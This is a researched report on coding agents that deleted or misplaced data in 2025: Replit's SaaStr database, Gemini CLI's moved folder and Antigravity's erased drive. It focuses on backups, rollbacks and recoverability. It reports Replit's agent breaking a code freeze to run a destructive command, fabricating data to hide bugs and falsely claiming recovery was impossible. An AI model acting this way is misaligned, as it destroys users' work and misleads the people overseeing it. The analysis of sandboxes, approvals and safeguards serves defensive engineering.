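# Destructive Actions by Coding Agents in Production Systems: What Could Be Recovered, and Why

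## Coding agents, production data and the ways deleted data can come back

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files, running commands and calling online services. In 2025 and 2026, several coding agents deleted databases or files that people relied on, in some cases after being explicitly told to change nothing. How much harm such a deletion does depends largely on its recoverability: whether anyone can restore the data, who can, how completely and how fast. Recoverability also affects whether an agent's decisions are "low-stakes", which in AI alignment research means that no small number of them matters much.

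### How a coding agent runs a command

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, carries out what the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's task, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of commands before the model produces a message for the user.

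Each output shapes the agent's next request. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data or infrastructure, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The agent can take such an action in the middle of a chain like this one, in response to an error message that the user never read.

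A rule such as "do not touch the database" is added to the prompt as text, so it influences what the model requests but does not block anything. The rule can also be lost when a long conversation fills the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Claude Code then summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early on.

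Firmer limits have to come from outside the model. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes two of them. A sandbox enforces limits on which files the agent's commands can change and whether they can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Codex users can switch off both by setting the sandbox to "danger-full-access" and approvals to "never". Even when the sandbox is on, Bolin notes, it covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects from outside servers must supply their own guardrails, and such tools are a common way to give an agent access to databases and hosting services.

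Approval prompts probably block fewer commands than their number suggests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier. It grants that most prompts likely concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. The sessions that bypass prompts matter more for destructive actions because nobody has to review a command before it runs, though some of these sessions presumably take place in disposable environments.

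A coding agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it. Anthropic says of Claude, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A developer's computer often holds access tokens, which are stored credentials that let a program act on a service with the permissions granted to the token. A server that receives a valid token executes the request, whether a person typed it or a model generated it. If someone created the token for a small job but gave it rights over a whole account, the agent has those rights too.

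### Production and development

Production is the live system, which holds the data that real users depend on. Engineers normally write and test changes in a separate development environment, a copy of the system with its own database, often full of invented or outdated records. They separate the two because unfinished code fails often, and a failure in development does little harm. Coding agents also work by trial and error, running something, reading the error and running something else, so in production every attempt acts on the real data.

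Separating development from production keeps an agent out of production only if the agent can't get production credentials. If a file in the development folder contains a token that works on production, an agent working in that folder can use it to reach production.

Coding agents' undo functions tend to cover code but not production data. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic says that rewinding does not undo actions on databases, online services or deployments. On Replit, a service where people build and host applications by instructing an agent, a rollback restores the code but by default leaves the database as it is. Users can tick an option to include the development database, but restoring production data needs a separate procedure, which the rollback does not start. Replit's documentation nonetheless assures users that "you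 never have to worry about losing your work". Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it grades the harm agents do. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives overwriting a scratch file a 0 and deleting rows from a production database a 7.

### What deletion does

On a personal computer, deleting a file in the file manager usually moves it to the Recycle Bin or its equivalent. Coding agents work mostly through the command line, where the standard deletion commands skip the bin. Microsoft warns on its reference page for *del*, the basic Windows deletion command, that files deleted this way can't be retrieved. One option extends the command to all subdirectories, and another, quiet mode, turns off the request for confirmation.

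The warning is slightly overstated. According to Microsoft's instructions for a recovery tool, Windows marks a deleted file's space as free, but the contents can remain on the disk until another file takes that space. Until then, a recovery program may find them. Any use of the computer can create new files, so Microsoft advises people to use it as little as possible before attempting a recovery. An agent that continues its task or searches for the missing files may therefore overwrite them. Recovery is less likely on solid-state drives, and the tool does not support cloud storage or network shares.

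A cloud database customer has no disk to search, so what survives a deletion depends on the provider's rules and the options in the deletion request. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* sets out the rules for one of Amazon Web Services' managed database services, where an "instance" is a database server together with its data. Whoever sends the request chooses whether AWS takes a final snapshot and whether it keeps the automated backups. If the request does not keep them, AWS deletes the automated backups in the same geographical region and the customer cannot recover them, so a single command can remove a database and its most recent copies. Copies in another region remain, and snapshots the customer made by hand survive whichever options the request sets.

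AWS also offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks requests to delete a database. It is on by default for databases created in the browser console. But anyone with permission to change the database's settings can turn it off with one more command, without interrupting the service. It therefore works well against accidental deletion but poorly against an agent that treats the blocked request as an error to fix.

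Recovery sometimes depends on the cloud provider. AWS tells customers who have deleted an instance by mistake to contact its support staff immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". AWS does not guarantee recovery, so customers can hardly plan around it.

### Copies, and what destroys them together

A backup is a copy of data kept so that the data can be restored after a loss. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, distinguishes backups from archives by whether they can be loaded back into the application. A snapshot records the whole state of a database or disk at one moment. It can serve as a backup if it survives the loss of the original, but it can't restore anything users entered after that moment.

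Engineers can restore data to a point closer to the deletion by combining a full copy with a log of later changes. The database program PostgreSQL, for instance, logs every change to its data files. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator can restore an older full copy and replay the saved log, stopping just before the damaging command. This works only if the copy and the log since then are intact.

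Both are available only during the retention window, the period for which a provider keeps old versions or deleted data. Its length varies a great deal. Neon's *History window* gives the limits for its hosted PostgreSQL databases as 6 hours on the free plan and up to 7 or 30 days on paid plans. Setting the window to zero disables this kind of restoration. For Amazon's service, Neon lists a maximum of 35 days. With a six-hour window, a deletion on Friday evening that nobody notices until Saturday morning can no longer be reversed this way. In *Retaining automated backups*, its guidance for Aurora, another Amazon database service, AWS urges customers to take a final snapshot even if they keep the automated backups, because the snapshot, unlike the backups, does not expire.

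A soft delete hides data and marks it as deleted, but destroys it only after a delay, so it can be recovered in the meantime without a restore. Google says the delay is commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, and sees little reason to wait longer because people report most problems within 60 days. Cloud providers can add a hidden soft delete of their own, in which the customer's application loses access immediately but the provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks. During that time, the provider may be the only one able to recover it.

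Soft deletion does not protect data from operations that bypass it. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion-related code in a system they did not know well. Google was writing about people, but an agent that has just opened an unfamiliar project is in much the same position.

Whether one command can reach every copy of the data matters more than how many copies exist. A failure domain is everything that a single fault or command can destroy together. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) recommends isolating copies in different failure domains, so that some survive any foreseeable disaster. Which domains count as different depends on the disaster. Two data centres in different cities are separate domains for a fire, but a single domain for a command run with a token that has rights over both. An illustrative table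 in the paper lists remote mirrors as a remedy for events such as earthquakes, and rebuilding the data from a log as a remedy for sudden, widespread loss through malice or ignorance.

Replication keeps several synchronised copies of a live database, which protects against the loss of a machine. But Google warns that a replicated system pushes an errant deletion to all of the copies, probably before anyone can isolate the problem, so a replica doesn't help when a command empties the tables. Deleting the whole database server can have a different outcome. On AWS, if the server has a read replica (a synchronised copy that answers queries) in the same region, the replica becomes a standalone database when the original is deleted, and the data may be recoverable from it.

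A surviving copy may be empty, incomplete or unreadable. Google's engineers hold that only a full restore proves that a backup works, and they advise running such restores automatically and continuously. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends similar tests to customers. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data despite its safeguards. Google recovered more than 99% of it from an offline tape system sooner than it had estimated, and credits planning and many earlier simulations.

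### Measuring a recovery

Engineers describe a recovery by how much recent data is missing, expressed as a length of time, and by how long the service was down. AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* defines a target for each. The recovery point objective is the maximum acceptable time since the last point to which the data can be restored. The recovery time objective is the maximum acceptable delay between the interruption of service and its restoration. Each organisation sets its own limits.

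Suppose an online shop takes 40 orders an hour and backs up its database every night at 02:00. At 16:30 an agent deletes the database, and by 21:30 the staff have restored the backup. The shop was down for 5 hours and lost 14.5 hours of data, or 580 orders. The outage was within the shop's recovery time objective of eight hours, but the data loss far exceeded its recovery point objective of one hour. A surviving log of changes up to 16:29 would have let the staff recover nearly all of the orders, though it might not have shortened the outage.

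More frequent copies reduce the loss, but each copy takes time to make. In Google's example, exporting a database snapshot takes 40 minutes, so anyone who restores the latest one can lose up to 40 minutes of data. A full backup of the underlying file system may take hours, and loading it back probably takes as long.

Both measures miss some losses. Google describes an email provider that had a long outage, announced that its users' mail and contacts were gone for good, and found several days later that it could recover them. By then users had set up addresses elsewhere, and they did not come back when the data was restored.

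Four questions therefore apply to every case. Did a copy of the data exist when the agent ran the command? Did that copy survive the command, or did it share a failure domain with the original? Could the user or the provider's staff reach it, or did nobody know it existed? And what was still lost after restoration, whether recent records, days of service, or the labour of the people who rebuilt the rest?

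## Replit and the SaaStr database, July 2025

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent emptied the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a company that supports entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription, and the database held its records of executives and companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function worked and he got the data back.

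### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin was trying "vibe coding", in which the user describes the software in ordinary language and a model writes the code. He began posting about the project on 11 July and hoped to have a working app within 30 days, as Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin put more than 100 hours into the project, and CPO Magazine reports that about a week of use cost him $607 on top of his subscription.

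Gil writes that by the fourth day, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own, producing fake reports and adding invented people to the database. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Lemkin's complaint of 17 July, the eighth day, that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data". Some retellings confuse these earlier fabrications with the deletion. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, in the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, describes about 4,000 fake users as an attempt to hide the damage, which is unlikely because the agent was inventing people days earlier.

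Lemkin responded with a code freeze, which consisted of written instructions to leave the app as it was. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reproduces a message in which the agent cites the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" from a project file, replit.md. Exactly when the freeze was in force is unclear. In a ZDNet article that JikGuard reposted as *Bad vibes*, Lemkin tries and fails to roll back to good code, declares a freeze and goes to bed. Yet he wrote that "we rewrote core pages" the next day, so he seems to have relaxed the freeze for a while. The database was empty by the end of that day.

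LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that the agent admitted to running *npm run db:push* without asking. This command runs a script stored with the project. A script with this name normally changes the database's tables to match the definitions in the code, and it may drop a table and its rows where the two differ. By the agent's count, the loss came to 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Lemkin announced the deletion in a post describing the previous day. LatestLY dates the post to 18 July, but Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* puts his posts on the evening of Thursday 17 July, so the deletion probably happened on 16 or 17 July, US time.

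Outsiders can check little of this. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, and what is known about the command comes mostly from the agent's messages afterward. Those messages leave it unclear what deleted the records. The agent said it "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and then ran the command. If the tables were already empty, something else had removed the records; if a fault in the app only made them look empty, the command did the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem, and on 20 July he confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

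### The eleven warnings

Several accounts say that Lemkin repeatedly warned the agent in capital letters, but they disagree about what he warned it against. Leo's Lightbulbs says he told it eleven times not to touch production. The article that JikGuard reposted says he forbade changes to production code or data. In SaaStr's own account, the eleven warnings were about the code freeze, and the agent ignored them when it "continued making unauthorized code changes during active freeze periods".

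SaaStr's version deserves the most weight because it comes from the people who typed the warnings. By that account, Lemkin had imposed a general ban on changes, including changes to the database, and the agent broke it. He did not tell the agent eleven times to leave the production database alone. The agent still failed to follow instructions, but the instruction it broke was less specific than the popular version suggests.

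By the eleventh warning, Lemkin had good evidence that written instructions were not restraining the agent, but he had no stronger means of stopping it. SaaStr maintains that Replit's architecture made a true code freeze impossible to enforce.

### One database for development and production

Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and production, so an agent doing development work could reach live data. To build and test the app, the agent needed a database it could change, and the only one available held the executives' records. It did not have to find a stray access token or get around a barrier.

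In discussing what may have been its own fault, SaaStr writes that "we never thought preview and dev databases would be" the same one. According to SaaStr's summary of a podcast a few days later, Lemkin said he had learned from the start of his career to keep preview, staging and production servers apart. He attributed the shared database to speed, which he called "magic when you start". A beginner has only one database to think about, and the app works at once. This becomes a problem once the records are valuable and the agent is still experimenting on them.

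Lemkin could not simply have ticked a box to separate the two, because, as Runtime reports, Replit did not yet offer separate databases.

The Stack calls "production" a rather grand word for a pet project that Lemkin built in days to test Replit. Runtime describes the incident as isolated and says it harmed no actual user data. Both points affect how much the deletion could have harmed SaaStr, but they matter less for judging Replit's design, since an app with thousands of paying customers would have had the same shared database and the same agent working on it.

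### How the rollback worked

In May 2025, two months before the incident, Replit had introduced App History, a feature that could undo this kind of loss. Its rollback function had previously restored only code, but App History restored the database as well. Soto (2025) explained the mechanism in *Replit App History*, published on the website of Neon, which hosted the databases.

When a user created an app that needed to store data, Replit's agent set up a PostgreSQL database for it at Neon. Neon recorded every change to the data and kept the history, typically for up to seven days. From that history it could create a branch, a second database that starts in the state the first was in at a chosen moment. The branch points to data already in storage instead of copying it, and Neon stores only later changes separately (copy-on-write). Creating a branch is therefore almost instant, even for a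 large database.

In Replit, the agent or the user creates checkpoints, each of which is a saved state of the whole app. When a user wants to look at a checkpoint from three days ago, Replit requests a branch from Neon at the checkpoint's exact timestamp. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch, and a preview version of the app connects to it, so nothing the user tries there affects the current database. Replit then loads the code and the agent's memory from the time of the checkpoint and runs the app.

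Code and data have to come from the same point in time because each depends on the other. For instance, if the current code uses a column that the older database lacks, the app may fail even though every record is intact.

If the user decides to go back permanently, Replit promotes the branch to replace the app's current database. The user does not have to load a backup file or write repair scripts.

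Neon's storage records a command that empties the tables as one more change in the history, so the state just before it remains available until the retention window ends. The agent seems to have acted through the app's ordinary database connection, which let it alter the tables but not their history. The same failure could therefore affect both development and production data, but not the history. An agent with credentials for the hosting account might have been able to delete the tables and their history.

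Soto described the feature in general terms before the incident, and Lemkin wrote only that "the rollback did work". But Lemkin used Replit's built-in function on a Replit database, so Soto's description is probably close to what happened. LatestLY dates Lemkin's post about the successful rollback to 18 July, the same date as the post announcing the loss. If those dates are right, the recovery took a day or two at most.

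Accounts differ on who restored the data. Gil and Fortune report that Lemkin recovered it himself. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, from the Universidad de Alicante, quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's system completed it. Masad described the rollback function as "a one-click restore for your entire project state".

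### What a rollback discards

Rolling back to a checkpoint works by "discarding all changes made after that point", according to Replit's documentation from the time, as quoted by The Stack. Those changes include the user's and the agent's edits, changes to the database and the conversation with the agent. With a shared database, they also include whatever customers have entered since the checkpoint.

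Suppose the last checkpoint was made at 15:00, ten customers sign up over the next two hours, and the agent empties the table at 17:01. A checkpoint rollback can only return to a time when a checkpoint was made, so rolling back to 15:00 restores the older customers but loses the ten new ones. Neon's history still contains them, and a branch at 17:00 would have kept all ten.

According to Replit, its agent currently creates checkpoints after finishing a feature or reaching another milestone, and before it attempts to fix a critical problem. How much work a rollback loses therefore depends on when the agent last created a checkpoint, and an owner can't rely on a fixed recovery point objective of, say, one hour. It is unclear what Lemkin lost in his rollback, though the pages he had rewritten that day would have been at risk if the checkpoint was made before he rewrote them.

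Users can easily overlook that a rollback also removes their conversation with the agent. It may be their fullest record of what the agent did and why the data disappeared, so anyone who wants to investigate should save it before rolling back. Lemkin had already posted screenshots of his conversation. Replit now also lets users roll forward to a later checkpoint, but once they make new changes after a rollback, the later checkpoints become part of an alternate branch of the project's history.

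### The false report that recovery was impossible

The agent had told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not support databases and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Both statements were false, and the first contradicted Replit's documentation.

Lemkin called this lying. According to SFist, Replit attributed it to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident false statements. Masad said more specifically that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr lists this lack of access among the causes of the incident.

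Soto's article makes Masad's explanation more plausible. Until May 2025, Replit's rollback restored only code, so a model that had learned about Replit from older material and could not look up the current documentation might well give the outdated answer. This is conjecture, and it does not explain the claim that the agent had destroyed every version of the database, which older documentation would not have supported. Missing documentation also does not explain why the agent gave a definite answer instead of saying that it did not know.

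Lemkin could have found the right answer in Replit's quick-start guide within minutes, and The Stack has little sympathy for him. But Replit promised on its home page that software creation was "accessible to everyone, entirely through natural language", and a customer who believes that will ask the agent before opening a manual. Lemkin's failed attempt to roll back his code may also have made the agent's claim easier to believe. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he "would have challenged that".

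SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery". If Neon kept seven days of history and the agent emptied the tables on 17 July, the last good state would have expired on 24 July, even if nobody ran another command. A user who trusted the agent and spent that week looking for the original spreadsheets would have found afterward that the data could no longer be restored.

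Giving up can also do damage sooner. A user who thinks the data is gone may delete the broken app and start again, and could lose the app's checkpoints. Or the user may begin typing the records back into the emptied database. That leaves the old state intact for the moment, but a rollback would discard every new entry, so more work would be lost the longer the user kept typing. After several days, a user who learned about the rollback function would have to choose between the old records and the new ones, or find a way to merge them.

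The agent's claim also persisted in the press after the rollback succeeded. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". Analytics India Magazine wrote that "there was no way to reverse the operation". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on Replit's fix but still described the deletion as having happened "without warning or rollback". Anyone who relied on these articles would mistake a full or nearly full recovery for a permanent loss.

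### What Replit changed

Masad announced on 20 July that Replit had begun rolling out separate development and production databases, and the feature appeared in beta the next day. According to SaaStr, the agent now works on the development database by default, and Replit promised to move existing apps to this setup automatically. Lemkin replied to Masad, "Mega improvements - love it!" and kept using the service.

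According to Replit's *Development and production*, the separation is not automatic for every user. On its current infrastructure, Replit creates a production database when the user publishes an app, provided the development database contains data. If the development database is an older one hosted at Neon, the user has to turn on an option in the publishing settings.

Changes made in development can still reach production, because publishing applies changes in the database's structure, such as altered tables and columns, to the live version. If an agent removes a column in development and the user publishes without noticing, the live data in that column is presumably at risk. This is still far safer than Lemkin's arrangement, because nothing happens to the live data until the user publishes.

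Separating the development and production databases made recovery more complicated. In July 2025, a single rollback restored SaaStr's live records because the live database was also the development database. Production now needs its own restore, for which Replit's *Data recovery* gives Core plan subscribers seven days of history. Subscribers can choose the moment to restore to instead of relying on a checkpoint, so the ten customers in the example above could keep their accounts.

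Replit also offers daily backups of production databases. Restoring one replaces the current data, and the user must first type the word "restore" to confirm. Replit keeps the replaced data, but a user who restores the wrong backup needs Replit's support staff to get that data back.

Masad said that Replit would force its agent to search the company's documentation so that it would not give another false report. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, lists better use of documentation among that month's improvements. SaaStr expects the agent to now suggest a rollback when something goes wrong, which would help the users who most need it, those who would not think to look for the function. The change does not guarantee a correct answer, and SaaStr still advises companies to verify their recovery procedures without relying on an AI system for information about them.

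The last change was a planning mode, in which users can discuss an app with the agent but the agent cannot change code or data. Masad offered it as the answer to complaints that the agent ignored code freezes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* took him to mean that the agent would now obey a freeze command, but SaaStr said the mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

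SaaStr is right about this, because planning mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it. Once the user returns to building, even to change one page, the agent can also edit the rest of the app, and a freeze on those parts is again only an instruction in a prompt. SaaStr wants "immutable deployment controls" that block unauthorised changes regardless of who or what makes them.

The gap now matters less for live records, because an agent that ignores a freeze in development damages the development database instead of the live one. The app's code has no comparable protection. An agent can still rewrite pages that the owner wanted left alone. The owner has to notice the change and then go back to a checkpoint, which loses any good work done after that checkpoint.

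## Gemini CLI and the overwritten folder, July 2025

A few days after the Replit deletion, Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed a folder of his code while trying to move it. He wrote that each file had overwritten the one before it, and several news outlets repeated this. This was almost certainly wrong, because Gupta later found the files at the top level of his C: drive.

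### The request

Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. He calls himself a "curious PM [product manager] experimenting with vibe coding" and says he is not a developer. According to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), he was comparing Gemini CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code. Google had released Gemini CLI, which runs in a text terminal, the month before (Willison, *Gemini CLI*, 2025).

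Gupta started the agent in a test folder named claude-code-experiments. He asked it to rename the folder and "move all the existing files within this folder to 'anuraag_xyz project'". He had not forbidden the agent to change or delete anything. It failed at a task he had set, whereas the agent on Replit had broken a code freeze.

The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was running in. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts that the agent proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It gave the new folder the path "..\anuraag_xyz project". The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new folder should have appeared next to the old one. WinBuzzer interprets Gupta's request as asking for a subfolder, which his wording allows. If the agent had read it the same way, the files would probably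 have stayed inside the test folder, where the agent could look for them.

Gupta checked his desktop and found no new folder. He asked the agent to undo the move, but that failed too. The agent then wrote that it had sent the files "to an unknown location" and, a few lines later, "I have lost your data." The first statement was accurate, but it did not imply the second, which was the one that appeared in headlines.

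### The overwriting explanation

According to Gupta's analysis, the agent ran *mkdir* to create a new folder and did not notice that the command had failed. The agent then used the Windows command *move*, which also renames files. If the destination is an existing folder, *move* puts the file inside it. If nothing exists at the destination, *move* uses the last part of the path as the file's new name.

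So notes.txt would become a file called "anuraag_xyz project", with no extension, next to the test folder. The agent would then move app.py to the same path, replacing that file, and the contents of notes.txt would be gone. Then data.csv would replace app.py. One file would be left, with the contents of data.csv and the name Gupta had chosen for a folder.

Gupta warned readers not to rely too heavily on his analysis. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works, that AI had helped him analyse the failure and write it up, and that he would like experts to check it.

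Gupta had cited Microsoft's reference page for *move*, but several readers in the Hacker News thread *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* (2025) opened the page and could not find the behaviour he described. The agent had used a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for every file in the folder. Two commenters, layer8 and Ukv, said that when several files match the wildcard and the destination does not exist, Windows refuses the command with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." By their account, all three files in the example would have stayed where they were. Another commenter, llm_nerd, said that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. The two accounts conflict, but the files do not overwrite each other in either one.

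Each file could have overwritten the previous one if the agent moved them one at a time. Even then, *move* normally prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file. According to layer8, it doesn't prompt when run from a batch file (a saved script of commands), which may be how the agent ran it. But according to Gupta's own analysis, the agent used a single wildcard command to move the files.

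Gupta was working in PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command shell, which has its own version of *move*. llm_nerd considered that version free of these problems. The agent probably did not use it, because according to an earlier version of Gemini CLI's documentation, the agent's commands on Windows run through cmd.exe, the older shell.

If this explanation is right, the last file moved should also still exist under the folder's name. The commenter clippyplz looked for it in the output Gupta had published, but it wasn't there.

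### Where the files were

Another commenter, daxfohl, reasoned that the files "have to be somewhere", perhaps in the root folder, and advised searching further. Later in the Hacker News thread, suttontom quoted a reply that Gupta had posted under his own bug report on GitHub: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." Gupta apologised for the alarm and wrote that Gemini's responses, and the analysis he then got from Gemini and Claude, had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole".

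The quotation is second-hand, but suttontom linked to the original, and Gupta had little reason to invent a correction that embarrassed him. The correction also accounts for the missing leftover. It does not show whether he found every file, how long he had been without them, or how they got to where he found them.

Ukv had suspected that *mkdir* succeeded but that the path pointed somewhere unexpected. Quotation marks may have caused this, since the folder's name contains a space and the agent had to put the path in quotation marks. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), a repair that GitHub's coding agent made to an unrelated program, explains that when Node.js passes a quoted path to cmd.exe, it puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark to show that the mark is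 part of the text, but cmd.exe does not recognise this convention.

If Gemini CLI passed its commands the same way, cmd.exe would have read the extra backslash as the first character of the path. On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the drive. The two dots would then have had no effect, because the root has no parent directory. `mkdir` would have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project` without an error, and `move` would have put the files there.

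This is conjecture, but it fits where Gupta found the files and doesn't require any command to have failed. A similar fault seems to have affected another agent. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports losing games and other files to a deletion command. Someone replied on the forum that the scenario was familiar and connected it with quoting on Windows. A misread path did Gupta little harm because the command moved files, but the same mistake in a deletion command can empty whatever folder the path reaches.

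Gupta would probably not have caught the error at an approval prompt. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, the user sees the details of each shell command and must approve it before it runs. The command Gupta would have seen gave the correct folder name and location. If the quotation marks were the cause, the path changed only after he approved the command.

### Reading the folder back

Gupta's main criticism was that the agent never performed a read-after-write check. Such a check looks at the result of a change before relying on it, for example by listing a folder after creating it. This criticism holds up better than his account of the overwriting, although the agent did check one of the two folders. As clippyplz noted, the wildcard covered only top-level files, and the agent later found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them individually, so it must have looked at the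 source folder again. But the source folder would look the same whether the files had arrived safely, gone to the wrong place or overwritten each other, so the agent could have told the difference only by checking the destination.

The timing of the check also matters. In the three-file example, a check between *mkdir* and *move* would show that the folder does not exist, and the agent could stop with all three files intact. A check after the move would find only one file, with the other two already lost. A later check still helps if the files were only moved to the wrong place, because the agent or the user can find them.

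Programs usually check whether a command worked by reading its exit code, a number that is zero on success. That would have caught a failed *mkdir*, but not one that created the folder in the wrong place. Asking cmd.exe to list "..\anuraag_xyz project" might not have caught the error either, because the shell might have misread the path the same way and found the folder on C:. A better check would use another route, such as listing the parent folder and looking for the new name, or printing the destination's full path.

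The safest order is to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals by number, name and size, and only then delete the originals. This takes more time and disk space than a move, but a mistake in the first two steps leaves the originals intact.

Gemini CLI's limits made the search harder. Its shell commands had just moved files out of the project folder, which was now empty, but the agent told Gupta that its security constraints prevented it from searching outside that folder. Only Gupta, who could search the whole drive, was able to recover the files.

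### A folder that was overwritten

The kind of loss Gupta described does occur. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Mac user reports asking Cursor's agent to rename hundreds of images by changing the first part of each name and keeping its number. The agent wrote a loop that used a feature of the bash command shell to extract the number, but ran it in zsh, another shell, where that feature returned nothing. Every file therefore received the same new name, and each replaced the one before it. Only one of about 883 images remained. About 250 files that the user had asked the agent to leave alone were unharmed.

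Moving a file within a drive normally changes only its entry in the file system, which records its name and location, and leaves its contents where they are on the disk. Someone who has lost track of the file can search for its name, and no retention window limits how long they have to find it. When one file replaces another under the same name, the replaced file loses its entry, and a search by name finds only the file that replaced it.

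The replaced contents may remain on the disk for a while, as they may after a command-line deletion. A reply on the Cursor forum put the odds of recovering the images with special software at "medium". It also suggested looking for older versions in any cloud folder that had synced the images, and for the originals on the camera or phone used to take them. The user had already looked for local snapshots and found none, and the report describes no recovery.

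A check beforehand would have taken almost no effort. The forum reply recommends a dry run, in which the agent prints each old name beside its proposed new name without renaming anything. Here it would have printed 883 lines, all with the same new name. The agent could also have used a form of the rename command that does not replace existing files. That would have renamed the first image and left the other 882 unchanged.

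### Backups, checkpoints and the test folder

Gupta did not need a backup because the original files had survived. If they had overwritten each other, recovery would have depended on whether he had already set up a backup or a version history of the code, and readers of his post suspected he had neither.

Gemini CLI had a feature that might have helped. In *Another AI fail*, a discussion of the incident on the social network Lemmy, the commenter aramova noted that the program had a sandbox and "a revert method you can enable". The wording implies that this checkpoint feature was off by default, and a newcomer running a first comparison could easily not know about it. aramova did not say whether it covered files moved by shell commands, which Gupta would have needed. If the program took checkpoints only before the agent used its own file-editing tool, it would have taken none during this incident.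 A checkpoint of the entire project folder before each command could have been used to restore the files without finding out where they had gone.

Working in a test folder limited what Gupta could lose. The wildcard matched only what was in that folder, and Mashable describes the code there as purely experimental. But the folder did not confine the agent's commands, which wrote to a part of the drive unrelated to the project. A sandbox limited to the test folder also would not have prevented a real chain of overwrites inside it, as daxfohl also pointed out.

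Gupta later advised other vibe coders to restrict the agent to one folder, write milestones into its instruction file, and push the code to GitHub at each milestone. Only pushing to GitHub creates a copy that would survive the loss of the folder. Saving versions with the version-control program git without pushing them elsewhere offers weaker protection, because git keeps its history in a hidden subfolder of the project, and an agent that can delete the code can usually delete that subfolder too.

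### Google's response and the uncorrected record

Google had not responded to Mashable when Mashable published its report. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) mentions "urgent patches" from Google, but the entry covers both the file loss and a flaw that let unauthorised code run and data leak, and the patches probably addressed that flaw. According to a later documentation page, Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Windows commands run in PowerShell instead of cmd.exe. If cmd.exe misread the quotation marks, that change may have removed the cause, though nothing connects it to Gupta's report.

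Gupta's correction spread much less widely than his original post. The OECD entry lists "irreversible data loss". Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reported that only the last file had survived. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats Gupta's claim that the agent "permanently deleted his files", but links to the GitHub discussion where he withdrew it. A researcher counting permanent losses from these summaries will include one that, by Gupta's later account, did not happen.

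## Google Antigravity and the erased drive, late 2025

A coding agent in Antigravity, Google's new programming environment, deleted the contents of a Windows user's D: drive on 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026). Gupta had eventually found his files elsewhere on his computer, but recovery software failed to restore most of this user's files. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the user had copies of most of his work on another drive.

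### Clearing a cache

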